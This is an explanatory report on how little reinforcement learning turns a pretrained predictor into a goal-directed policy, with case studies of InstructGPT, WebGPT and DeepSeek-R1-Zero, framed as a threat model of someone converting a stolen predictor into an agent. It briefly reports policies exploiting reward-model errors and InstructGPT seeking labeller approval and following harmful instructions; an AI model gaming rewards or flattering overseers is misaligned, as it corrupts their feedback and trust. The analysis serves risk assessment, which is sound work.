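# How little reinforcement learning turns a pretrained predictor into a goal-directed policy

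## What separates a predictor from a policy, and how the distance is measured

If someone stole an AI model that only predicts, how much further training would make it pursue goals? Developers face a similar question whenever they build a chatbot or a coding assistant, because they train it in two stages. Pretraining adjusts a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network predicts a very large body of data well. All later training is called post-training, and it turns a system that continues text into one that carries out tasks.

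In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building a powerful system that never acquires goals. Their "Scientist AI" would explain data and estimate probabilities. They concede that bad actors could turn it into an unguarded agent without any training, by asking it what to do to reach a goal, doing it, and feeding back what happened. Whether a bad actor would need more than that depends on how far a predictor is from an agent to begin with.

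### From prediction to policy

A language model is trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in a document, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and pretraining raises the probability of the token that came next. The result is a pretrained predictor, or base model. It can write the second half of a recipe when given the first. Given an exam question, it may write an answer or four more questions, because documents that contain one exam question often contain others.

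A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A chess program's policy, for example, takes a position and returns a move. A language model becomes a policy when somebody treats its outputs as actions, such as by having a program execute the commands it writes. This requires no change to the network. Turning the model into a goal-directed policy, one that favours some outcomes over others and chooses outputs that bring them about, may take more work.

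Supervised fine-tuning uses the same training method as pretraining, but on samples of the wanted output written by people or another model. Training raises the probability of those samples token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead produces its own attempts, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the well-scored attempts more probable and the others less so. The reward may come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a mechanical check, such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes a test, in which case it is called a verifiable reward. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and scores each one against the group's average.

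Supervised fine-tuning and RL have very similar training signals. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) writes each as a sum of log-probabilities over the tokens of an output y. Supervised fine-tuning takes y from a dataset, while RL samples y from the model and multiplies the sum by the reward R(y). In this simplest form, an attempt with zero reward contributes nothing, so the model has to succeed by chance before RL can reinforce anything.

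### The three pillars of agency

LawZero, the organisation developing the Scientist AI, breaks agency into three components. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, call them pillars and treat each as a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that serves them. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, including by reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and Bengio and colleagues argue that removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of the system.

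Post-training mainly affects goal-directedness. Affordances come mostly from a scaffold, which is ordinary software outside the network that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its outputs. Intelligence comes largely from pretraining, though researchers disagree about how much RL adds. Someone who stole a capable predictor would therefore already have the most expensive pillar to build. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining barrier is weak in ordinary language models, writing that a text predictor "can easily be given goal-directedness" by scaffolding, instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on requests and good responses) or RL.

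Their definition of goal-directedness is more precise than everyday usage. A goal-directed system breaks the symmetry between outcomes by preferring one to another, all else being equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained to report the probability of each category has no preference, but it acquires one if its designer gives one category double weight. By this standard, a model tuned with RL to get arithmetic right is also goal-directed, in a thin sense, because its preference concerns only the answer. An agent that runs a laboratory for a week needs a preference that holds across thousands of steps, so evidence about the arithmetic model applies to it only partly.

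People write text to persuade, sell, coordinate and win, so a model of human text is partly a model of people pursuing goals. Fornasiere and colleagues note that such a model often imitates agentic behaviour when its context sets up a goal. A base model therefore already produces goal-directed outputs with some probability, and converting a non-agentic predictor into one that acts toward goals then largely means raising that probability.

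### Reinforcement learning as reweighting

Developers often run RL with a penalty for leaving the base model. The training then maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one samples outputs from the new model, takes the logarithm of the ratio between their new and old probabilities, and averages. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximises this objective exactly. Written for a model that responds to a prompt, it is:

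p\*(y|x) = p0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt or situation and y is a complete output. The base model gives y with probability p0(y|x), and the best policy gives it with probability p\*(y|x). The reward is r(x,y), and the exponential turns it into a positive multiplier. The parameter β sets the penalty for departing from the base model, so a small β lets the reward dominate and a large one keeps the policy close to the base model. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, so for a given x, p\* is proportional to p0 · exp(r/β).

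Suppose the base model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, and a success earns 1 and a failure 0. With β at 1, the multiplier on successes is about 2.7, and the success rate rises only to 2.7%. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the rate rises to 99.6%. The same multiplier raises a one-in-a-million success rate only to 2.2%, and an output with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. If every output earns the same reward, the multiplier cancels against Z and the base model is unchanged. This fits the definition of goal-directedness, because the reward makes one outcome count for more than another. The classifier with double weight on one category follows the same formula with a multiplier of two.

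Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior belief, the reward as the evidence, and the tuned policy as the updated belief. They point out that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, so the model collapses onto a single output if that one alone scores highest. They also observe that training is only one way to reach the updated distribution. The crudest alternative is filtering, which means sampling from the base model and keeping only the outputs that pass a test.

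The same formula holds when y is an agent's whole course of action. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applied it to language-model agents in simulated shopping, science experiments and Minecraft-style crafting, without changing the language model. Several copies of the agent ran in parallel while a small, separately trained network estimated how promising each run was. At intervals, the software dropped weak runs and duplicated strong ones. As the number of parallel runs grows, the surviving runs approach samples from p\*, provided the network's estimates are accurate.

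The formula describes the optimum of training with a penalty, but real training may stop short of that optimum or reach a different policy, and many recent runs omit the penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) partly address these concerns in *RL's Razor*. They prove that with a pass-or-fail reward, and under some regularity conditions, RL of the common policy-gradient type converges to the successful policy nearest the base model even without a penalty. This happens because RL trains on the model's own samples, so each update shifts probability among outputs the model already produces. They acknowledge that neural networks do not strictly satisfy the conditions of the proof, but in their experiments on 3-billion-parameter language models and a simulated robot arm, RL stayed closer to the starting model than supervised fine-tuning did at equal skill. The formula is less informative about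 how a tuned model behaves outside the tasks that earned the reward, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats as a separate question.

### What a rare success costs

With a pass-or-fail reward, let p be the probability that the base model's output succeeds. Restricting the model to successful outputs while keeping their relative odds divides each one's probability by p. The logarithm of new over old probability is therefore log(1/p) for every successful output, and so is the average. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other policy that always succeeds is closer to the base model. In bits, this distance is log2(1/p), where each bit is one doubling of probability.

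If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average.

| Base probability of success | Average attempts until the first success | Distance to a model that always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.16 | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| 0.01 | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |

As p falls from 0.16 to one in a million, the distance grows about eightfold, while the expected number of attempts to find the behaviour grows by a factor of 160,000. A rare behaviour can therefore be quite close to the base model by this measure and still take a very large number of attempts to find. When p is high enough for the behaviour to appear regularly, RL performs elicitation, which means making a model reliably use an ability it already has with some probability. A behaviour with a tiny p lies outside the model's support, the set of outputs probable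 enough to turn up in practice, so RL has no successes to reinforce.

When successes are rare, learning is slow even after they start to appear. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that the signal-to-noise ratio of a single attempt, in any direction the weights might move, cannot exceed the square root of p. That limit is 0.4 at p = 0.16 and 0.001 when p is one in a million. The number of attempts needed to average away the noise grows with the inverse square of the ratio, so it is again of order 1/p.

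Experiments have found something close to a threshold for whether RL learns a rare behaviour. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle game whose correct play they could compute exactly, then applied RL. When the right action was rare, each run learned it everywhere or not at all. The expected number of groups of attempts in which the action won at least once predicted the result, and about 35 such groups gave even odds of learning it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of k attempts contains a success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaged over a set of problems, this chance is pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k samples. With groups of 16, a behaviour at p = 0.16 would need about 37 groups, or 600 attempts, to reach even odds. At one in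 a million, it would need some 35 million attempts. These totals are order-of-magnitude guides at best, because the count of 35 shifted with the learning rate and other settings, and the largest model had 85 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier system.

Larger models show the same dependence. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that used RL to reward models for producing a particular quotation. Models that started with a reasonable probability of producing it learned to do so, while those with almost none, including an unmodified 8-billion-parameter base model, failed completely. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It defines coverage as the probability that a pretrained model places on high-quality responses, and shows that coverage is necessary and sufficient for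 post-training to succeed, and for picking the best of many samples. It also proves that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage as a by-product. If that also holds for scientific predictors, making one better at prediction makes it easier to convert into a policy.

On long tasks, modest differences in the reliability of a single step determine whether RL on the whole task is easy, laborious or hopeless. Suppose a task has 50 independent steps and all of them must go right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time already completes the task in about 60% of attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds in about 0.5% of attempts, or one in 194, which is still enough for RL to work with. At 50% per step, it succeeds about once in 10^15 attempts, and no practical amount of sampling would find a success.

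Real tasks are easier than this in some respects. An agent can notice a mistake and undo it, and a developer can reward intermediate steps, each of which takes only two attempts on average at 50% reliability. Demonstrations avoid the search entirely because someone else supplies the success. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, attributes the growth of "mid-training" to the shortage of examples of agents at work in ordinary internet text. Developers make up for this shortage by continuing pretraining on data that resembles the desired behaviour until enough attempts succeed for RL to begin. Someone converting a stolen predictor into a policy might also need this stage, which a count of RL compute alone would leave out.

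### Four yardsticks and why they disagree

Studies of post-training seldom report p for the behaviour that a security analyst cares about. They more often report the RL share (compute used for reinforcement learning divided by compute used for pretraining), the number of examples (demonstrations or practice problems), the number of parameters changed, or the distance from the base model (KL divergence, in bits or a similar unit).

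Of these measures, RL's share of training compute comes closest to a financial cost, but it depends on how compute is counted. Compute usually means arithmetic operations, and RL performs fewer of them per chip-hour because the model spends much of its time generating attempts one token at a time. The research group Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but only 5–20% in RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, an RL share of 10% in operations is about 20% in chip-hours. The share also shrinks as the pretraining run grows, even if the amount of RL stays the same, so a small percentage of a very large run can still be more than someone who stole the pretrained model could afford.

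Most of that compute goes into producing attempts, and the model learns little from each one. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that an RL episode provides about one bit of information regardless of its length, while supervised learning provides more with every token. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to a base model, went through 5.3 million episodes. By this estimate, it absorbed about 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts GPT-4's pretraining at roughly ten trillion tokens, with about three bits of storage in the weights for each. The essay on information-theoretic inefficiency adds that RL's few bits matter a lot because all of them concern success at the task, whereas most of what pretraining absorbs does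 not.

Counting examples can understate how much training took place, because RL can attempt the same problem many times. Morris and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 7,500 grade-school maths problems, going through the set three times with four attempts per problem, for a total of 90,000 attempts. They adjusted only 13 numbers, totalling 26 bytes, and accuracy on the test problems rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. The size of the RL gain is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists the model at 88.2% before this training. Across the six maths tests in that table, adjusting 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1, about two thirds of the gain from full training. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures only the last part of the change from a base model.

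When developers let RL update every weight, the number of weights that change depends partly on rounding. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL and found between 68.5% and 96% of parameters effectively unchanged. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. In their own experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues then traced the effect to bfloat16, a compact number format in which very small changes are rounded away. With a finer format, the trained models performed identically, but no parameters remained unchanged. RL's updates are small, but the 86% figure may reflect the number format as much as the training.

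Distance from the base model comes closest to measuring behaviour, but it needs the most care because it depends on the inputs tested and on which model is sampled. Suppose tuning only restricts a base model to its successes, which it produces with probability p. The distance is log2(1/p) bits when sampled from the tuned model, but infinite when sampled from the base model, which still produces failures that the tuned model never does. Two equally skilled models can also lie at different distances, as Shenfeld and colleagues found for RL and supervised fine-tuning. They propose using the distance, sampled from the base model on the new task, to predict how much a model forgets. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52. A short distance therefore suggests,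 but does not guarantee, that a thief could keep the predictor's scientific knowledge intact.

A scaffold can improve an agent without affecting most of these measures. Hwang and colleagues left the language model's parameters unchanged and trained only a small network that judged the runs. The resulting agents still beat agents trained with GRPO once they had enough parallel runs to choose from. This shifted compute from training to operation, where it is needed again for every task and is not included in the RL share or the parameter count.

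## InstructGPT: human feedback for under two percent of pretraining compute

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, only to predict text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that pretraining used 300 billion tokens and 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, so the total was about 3 × 10^23 operations.

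Customers needed carefully built prompts to get useful work from GPT-3. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more requests for stories. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options, although it answered the question in about half of its attempts. In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT, a family of further-trained models, had become the default for customers.

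### Demonstrations, a reward model and PPO

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three stages of training. They hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers, and began with supervised fine-tuning on 12,725 prompts with human-written responses. Labellers wrote 11,295 of these prompts, and the rest came from customers. The responses averaged 38 tokens on the labellers' prompts and 88 on the customers'. Including those in a validation set, the responses totalled about 620,000 tokens, or one for every 480,000 tokens in GPT-3's pretraining. The researchers trained the model on 16 passes through the training set.

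For the second stage, labellers ranked between four and nine model responses to each of 33,207 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x,y). If labellers preferred response y1 to y2, the training minimised

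−log σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2))

where σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance that a labeller prefers y1, and a lead of one point means 73%. The finished reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group about 70% of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

The third stage was RL on 31,144 customer prompts, with no human-written answers. The model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the model's weights. PPO counts a response as good if it scores higher than a second network, the value function, predicted. It also clips its updates, so once a token's probability has moved about 20% in the favoured direction, the algorithm stops rewarding further movement on that batch. The run covered 256,000 responses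 in 500 batches of 512.

The full objective, which Ouyang and colleagues call PPO-ptx, has three terms:

average of [r(x,y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π0(y|x))] + γ · average of log π(z)

Here π is the model in training, π0 is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. The β term is the KL penalty, and the γ term continues next-token prediction alongside the RL, with eight pretraining passages for every response.

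OpenAI set β to 0.02. At that value, the exact optimum of the first two terms would multiply the odds of one response over another by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, for each point by which its reward was higher. Five hundred batches of clipped updates were very unlikely to get close to that optimum, so stopping early probably helped the penalty keep the tuned model from becoming so extreme. The penalty still mattered, because human ratings were poor both when OpenAI set β to zero and when it raised β to 2.

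### Where the compute went

Ouyang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or 0.13% of GPT-3's pretraining compute, and that PPO-ptx took 60, or 1.6%. PPO-ptx took slightly more compute than pretraining a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which took 55 petaflop/s-days.

Much of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went to training on pretraining text rather than to RL. The model trained on eight pretraining passages for each of 256,000 responses, or about two million passages. If each filled the model's 2,048-token window, they contained 4.2 billion tokens, or 1.4% of GPT-3's pretraining tokens. Processing them would have taken about 51 petaflop/s-days and left roughly 9, or 0.25% of pretraining compute, for generating responses, scoring them and learning from the scores.

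The pretraining passages were added to preserve old abilities and made little difference to which responses labellers preferred. A developer willing to accept some loss of ability could therefore have produced a similar instruction-follower for perhaps 0.4% of pretraining compute, including the supervised stage.

### What improved and what got worse

Labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, even though pretraining the larger model had taken about 130 times as much compute. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Part of that gap arose because GPT-3 did not process its input as a request to answer. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a text prefix that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and with the better prefix, the preference for InstructGPT fell to 71%.

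The choice of examples mattered more than their number. OpenAI also fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The public collections consisted largely of tasks easy to mark automatically, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. InstructGPT also followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although more than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English and little of it concerned code.

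The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the full GPT-3 on usefulness but not on knowledge. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, it scored 55% without worked examples, while GPT-3 scored 78%.

RL without the pretraining mix also damaged some abilities of the full-sized model. The scores below come from tests whose prompts included worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO only | PPO-ptx |
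|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage, F1 score) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage, F1 score) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU score) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The mix repaired most of the damage, but the DROP score without worked examples still fell from 27.5 to 15.2. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, OpenAI raised the KL penalty coefficient β to a hundred times its usual value and did not recover the lost scores. Someone with only a model's weights would have to find a replacement for the original pretraining data to use the mix.

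### A policy that lasts for one reply

Ouyang and colleagues describe the training setup as a bandit environment, the simplest kind of RL problem. The model receives a prompt and responds, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. Nothing that happens afterwards affects the reward, so the training does not encourage the model to plan beyond the current reply or to influence what the user does next. The result is goal-directed in the limited sense that it favours replies a labeller would probably approve of.

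Some of InstructGPT's faults are consistent with seeking approval. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately, then listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

Within a reply, the model also adopted whatever aim the prompt gave it. Labellers had prioritised helpfulness during training, and InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, the full-sized model scored 0.40 on an automatic measure of toxicity, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3.

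OpenAI said at the time that the process "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. It argued that fine-tuning had limited capacity to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The frog and the code question fit this explanation, since GPT-3 could handle both kinds of request with the right prompt or enough attempts. But a small share of compute is weak evidence by itself, because it does not measure how much a model learned.

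Later work on reasoning has mostly supported OpenAI's interpretation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short RL runs mainly draw out existing ability, while sustained training can also improve reasoning modestly. Short runs can still change performance a lot. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), RL that was brief relative to the model's earlier training contributed to gains of 20 to 30 points on competition mathematics. Other developers have since made RL a much larger part of their training budgets.

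### Measuring the gain in pretraining compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques for improving a model after pretraining, including InstructGPT. Where the data allowed, they converted the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to increase to reach the same score without the enhancement. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved the score as much as five times the pretraining compute would have.

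The one-time compute for fine-tuning was typically below 1% of pretraining compute, and most of the gains exceeded 5. The table gives a selection, including one of the exceptions to the 1% figure.

| Enhancement | Fine-tuning, as share of pretraining | Cost per use, relative to before | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (a web browser) | 0.01% | 1× | over 13 on answering questions |
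| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | 0.1% | 1× | over 20 on some factual and maths tests |
| InstructGPT | 0.31% | 1× | over 3,900 on following instructions |
| Minerva (training on cleaned scientific text) | 10% | 1× | about 5 in science, over 67 in maths |
| LATS (a scaffold that searches over possible actions) | none | about 80× | over 10 on programming |

The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT is the product of two estimates, 30 and 130. Supervised fine-tuning improved labellers' ratings by more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and RLHF improved them again, by more than a 130-fold increase would. Davidson and colleagues call this figure overly optimistic, because the RL had optimised for the same human preferences that the ratings measured. They found no gain on many standard language tests.

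A high ratio can also mean that extra pretraining hardly helps with the task. A larger predictor is better at continuing documents, but it may be no more likely to carry out a request. For instruction following, the ratio therefore compares fine-tuning with an unsuitable alternative. It cannot be applied at all to tasks that a bare language model cannot perform, such as operating laboratory equipment, which is why Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many agent scaffolds. The ratio is therefore least informative about the abilities that matter most for turning a predictor into an agent.

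Davidson and colleagues' estimate for InstructGPT, 0.31%, is also much lower than 1.8%, the total of OpenAI's two figures. They counted tokens instead of using the reported compute, and estimated 426 million tokens for the demonstrations (0.14% of GPT-3's pretraining tokens) and 524 million for the RL responses (0.17%). The figure for demonstrations almost matches OpenAI's 0.13%, so nearly all of the difference is in RL. Their count leaves out the pretraining passages, which would add about 1.4 percentage points. It also leaves out generating and scoring responses, because it covers only the tokens that the model trained on. The lower figure is closer to the compute needed to change the model's behaviour, and the higher one to the compute needed to do so while keeping its other abilities.

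### WebGPT, an early browsing agent

WebGPT needed the least fine-tuning of the systems in the table that needed any, and it was closer to being an agent than InstructGPT was. To build it, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to research answers to questions from Reddit. At each step, the model read a summary of its situation, including the question and part of the current page, and issued one command. It could search, follow a link, scroll, find text on the page, save a quotation or stop. The software carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only memory of earlier steps. After up to 100 actions, the model wrote an answer using the quotations it had saved.

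Nakano and colleagues expected unmodified GPT-3 to fail at using the browser because it did not know the command format. But it already had most of the underlying skills, such as reading comprehension and combining information into an answer. They used 6,209 human demonstrations to teach it to browse, and 21,548 human comparisons between answers to train and test a reward model. The best system generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69%.

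This system used no RL. Nakano and colleagues did try PPO, with the reward model scoring only the end of each browsing session. Searches were therefore rewarded according to the answers they led to. People preferred the RL model to the imitation-trained model 58% of the time. Choosing the best of 64 answers from the imitation-trained model raised that to 68%, and combining the two methods added little benefit.

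RL had also moved the model further from its starting point. The KL divergence from the imitation-trained model was about 17 bits per session, whereas picking the best of 64 gives at most 6 bits, because it can raise the probability of any one outcome at most 64-fold. Nakano and colleagues suggest that RL may have exploited errors in the reward model, and that repeated attempts help on an unpredictable web because the system can visit many more sites before choosing. But every question then requires 64 browsing sessions.

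Davidson and colleagues estimate WebGPT's gain at about 13 because an eightfold increase in demonstrations helped more than enlarging the model from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. Their estimate that this training took 0.01% of pretraining compute is probably too low, because it assumes 800 tokens per demonstration, but the model reads a new summary before every command. At 40 commands per demonstration and 800 tokens per command, three passes through the data would come to 0.2% of GPT-3's pretraining tokens. The estimate also excludes the RL run and the reward model, which they put at another 0.01%. Even so, teaching GPT-3 to imitate people using a browser very likely took less than 1% of its pretraining compute.

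### Costs outside the ratio

Human labour cost more than these percentages suggest. A WebGPT demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for a total of about 5,100 hours. The work was done by 56 contractors, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree. At an assumed $20 an hour, that is about $100,000. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute to train GPT-4, which took roughly 60 times as many operations as training GPT-3. At the same price per operation, 0.2% of GPT-3's pretraining would cost less than $2,000. Ouyang and colleagues do not report their labellers' hours, but they collected more than twice as many demonstrations as the WebGPT team and asked labellers to rank up to nine responses at a time.

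Trial runs add to the compute. OpenAI compared five learning rates for supervised fine-tuning of the largest model. If all five runs went to completion, they would have taken about 25 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for one. OpenAI also tried 175-billion-parameter reward models but chose the smaller one because the larger ones were unstable in training. Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection and all training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they do not specify the fraction.

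The ratios also exclude staff and access to users. The InstructGPT paper has 20 authors, who screened labellers, wrote their instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Customers already using earlier versions of the model supplied most of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for RL. A developer with no customers would have to write or buy prompts, as OpenAI did for its first version by asking labellers to write them.

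## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model

InstructGPT needed people to write demonstrations, rank responses and supply prompts. In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose RL used no demonstrations and no human ratings. Guo, Yang and colleagues (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) gave a base model questions with known answers, let it try each one 16 times, and reinforced the correct attempts. Because no other training came between pretraining and RL, the experiment isolates the effect of RL on a large predictor.

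### Questions, a template and a checker

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts that saves compute.

To get answers instead of continuations, Guo and colleagues placed each question inside a fixed template a few sentences long. The template introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant who first reasons and then answers, with tags around each part. It includes no worked example or advice on how to reason, because they wanted to see which strategies RL would produce on its own. Even a template this simple changes a base model's behaviour. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition maths questions to six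 base models. V3-Base was the least likely of the six to answer when questions came without a template, and the template made it more likely to answer.

DeepSeek's reasoning questions included about 26,000 in maths, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. Software marked every attempt. In maths, it compared the final answer with a reference and awarded 1 or 0, and in programming, it ran the code against tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. Attempts that kept the reasoning inside its tags earned a second reward, but the scoring did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The researchers decided against a learned reward model like InstructGPT's because they had found that a policy can exploit such a model's errors during long RL runs.

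The science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a random guess earned the reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time. On most of the other questions, early rewards depended on what the base model could already do.

### GRPO, worked through on one group of answers

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, samples a group of G outputs for each question q and scores them. It then adjusts the policy π to increase the average, over many questions, of

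(1/G) · Σ [ min(ρᵢ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · Dᵢ ]

where the sum runs over the outputs oᵢ in the group, and

- Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r) is the advantage, which compares the output's reward rᵢ with the rewards of its group
- ρᵢ = π(oᵢ|q) / πold(oᵢ|q) is the output's probability now, divided by its probability when the model generated it
- Dᵢ = πref(oᵢ|q)/π(oᵢ|q) − log(πref(oᵢ|q)/π(oᵢ|q)) − 1 estimates the KL divergence from a reference model.

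Leaving aside the format reward, suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets 2 right. The mean reward is 2/16, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.331. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = 2.65, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.125)/0.331 = −0.38. Training makes the two right answers more probable and the fourteen wrong ones less probable. The advantages sum to zero, with the right answers totaling +5.3 and the wrong ones −5.3.

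Each correct answer is reinforced more strongly when correct answers are rare. If only one of the 16 answers had been right, its advantage would have been 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct answer if eight had been right. When all 16 answers are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean, so the question provides no signal.

The clipping works as in InstructGPT's PPO, with ε setting the limit. DeepSeek credits a wide clipping range with improving its results.

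DeepSeek set the penalty coefficient β to 0.001. The exact optimum of the penalised objective would then multiply the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by e^1000, so the penalty hardly limits the final policy. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's changes but didn't keep it close to the base model.

GRPO's main advantage over PPO is that it needs less memory and compute, because it uses the group's average reward in place of a value network, which is typically about as large as the policy. When Guo and colleagues compared the two on maths problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but nearly matched it after careful tuning.

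### What 10,400 steps changed

In each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek tracked its progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The January 2025 preprint had reported 71.0% for single answers.

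A starting rate of 15.6% is high enough for RL to work well, because at that rate 93% of groups of 16 answers to a question contain at least one correct answer. The smallest change that raises the success rate from 15.6% to 77.9% has a KL divergence of only 1.4 bits per question. The actual divergence must have been larger, because some questions started well below the average and RL also changed the style and length of the answers.

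On MATH, an easier set of competition problems in five grades of difficulty, the model soon reached 90–95% on the three easiest grades. Accuracy on the hardest grade rose from about 55% to 90%. RL mostly made the model more reliable there, on problems the base model could already solve about half the time.

Some AIME problems may have leaked into pretraining, since the contest took place before V3-Base's July 2024 data cutoff. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledges that this cannot catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad (CNMO) took place after the cutoff, so it is a cleaner test. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, about twice the score of DeepSeek-V3, the general assistant that DeepSeek made from the same base model.

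| Test | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| CNMO 2024 (%) | – | 43.2 | 88.1 |
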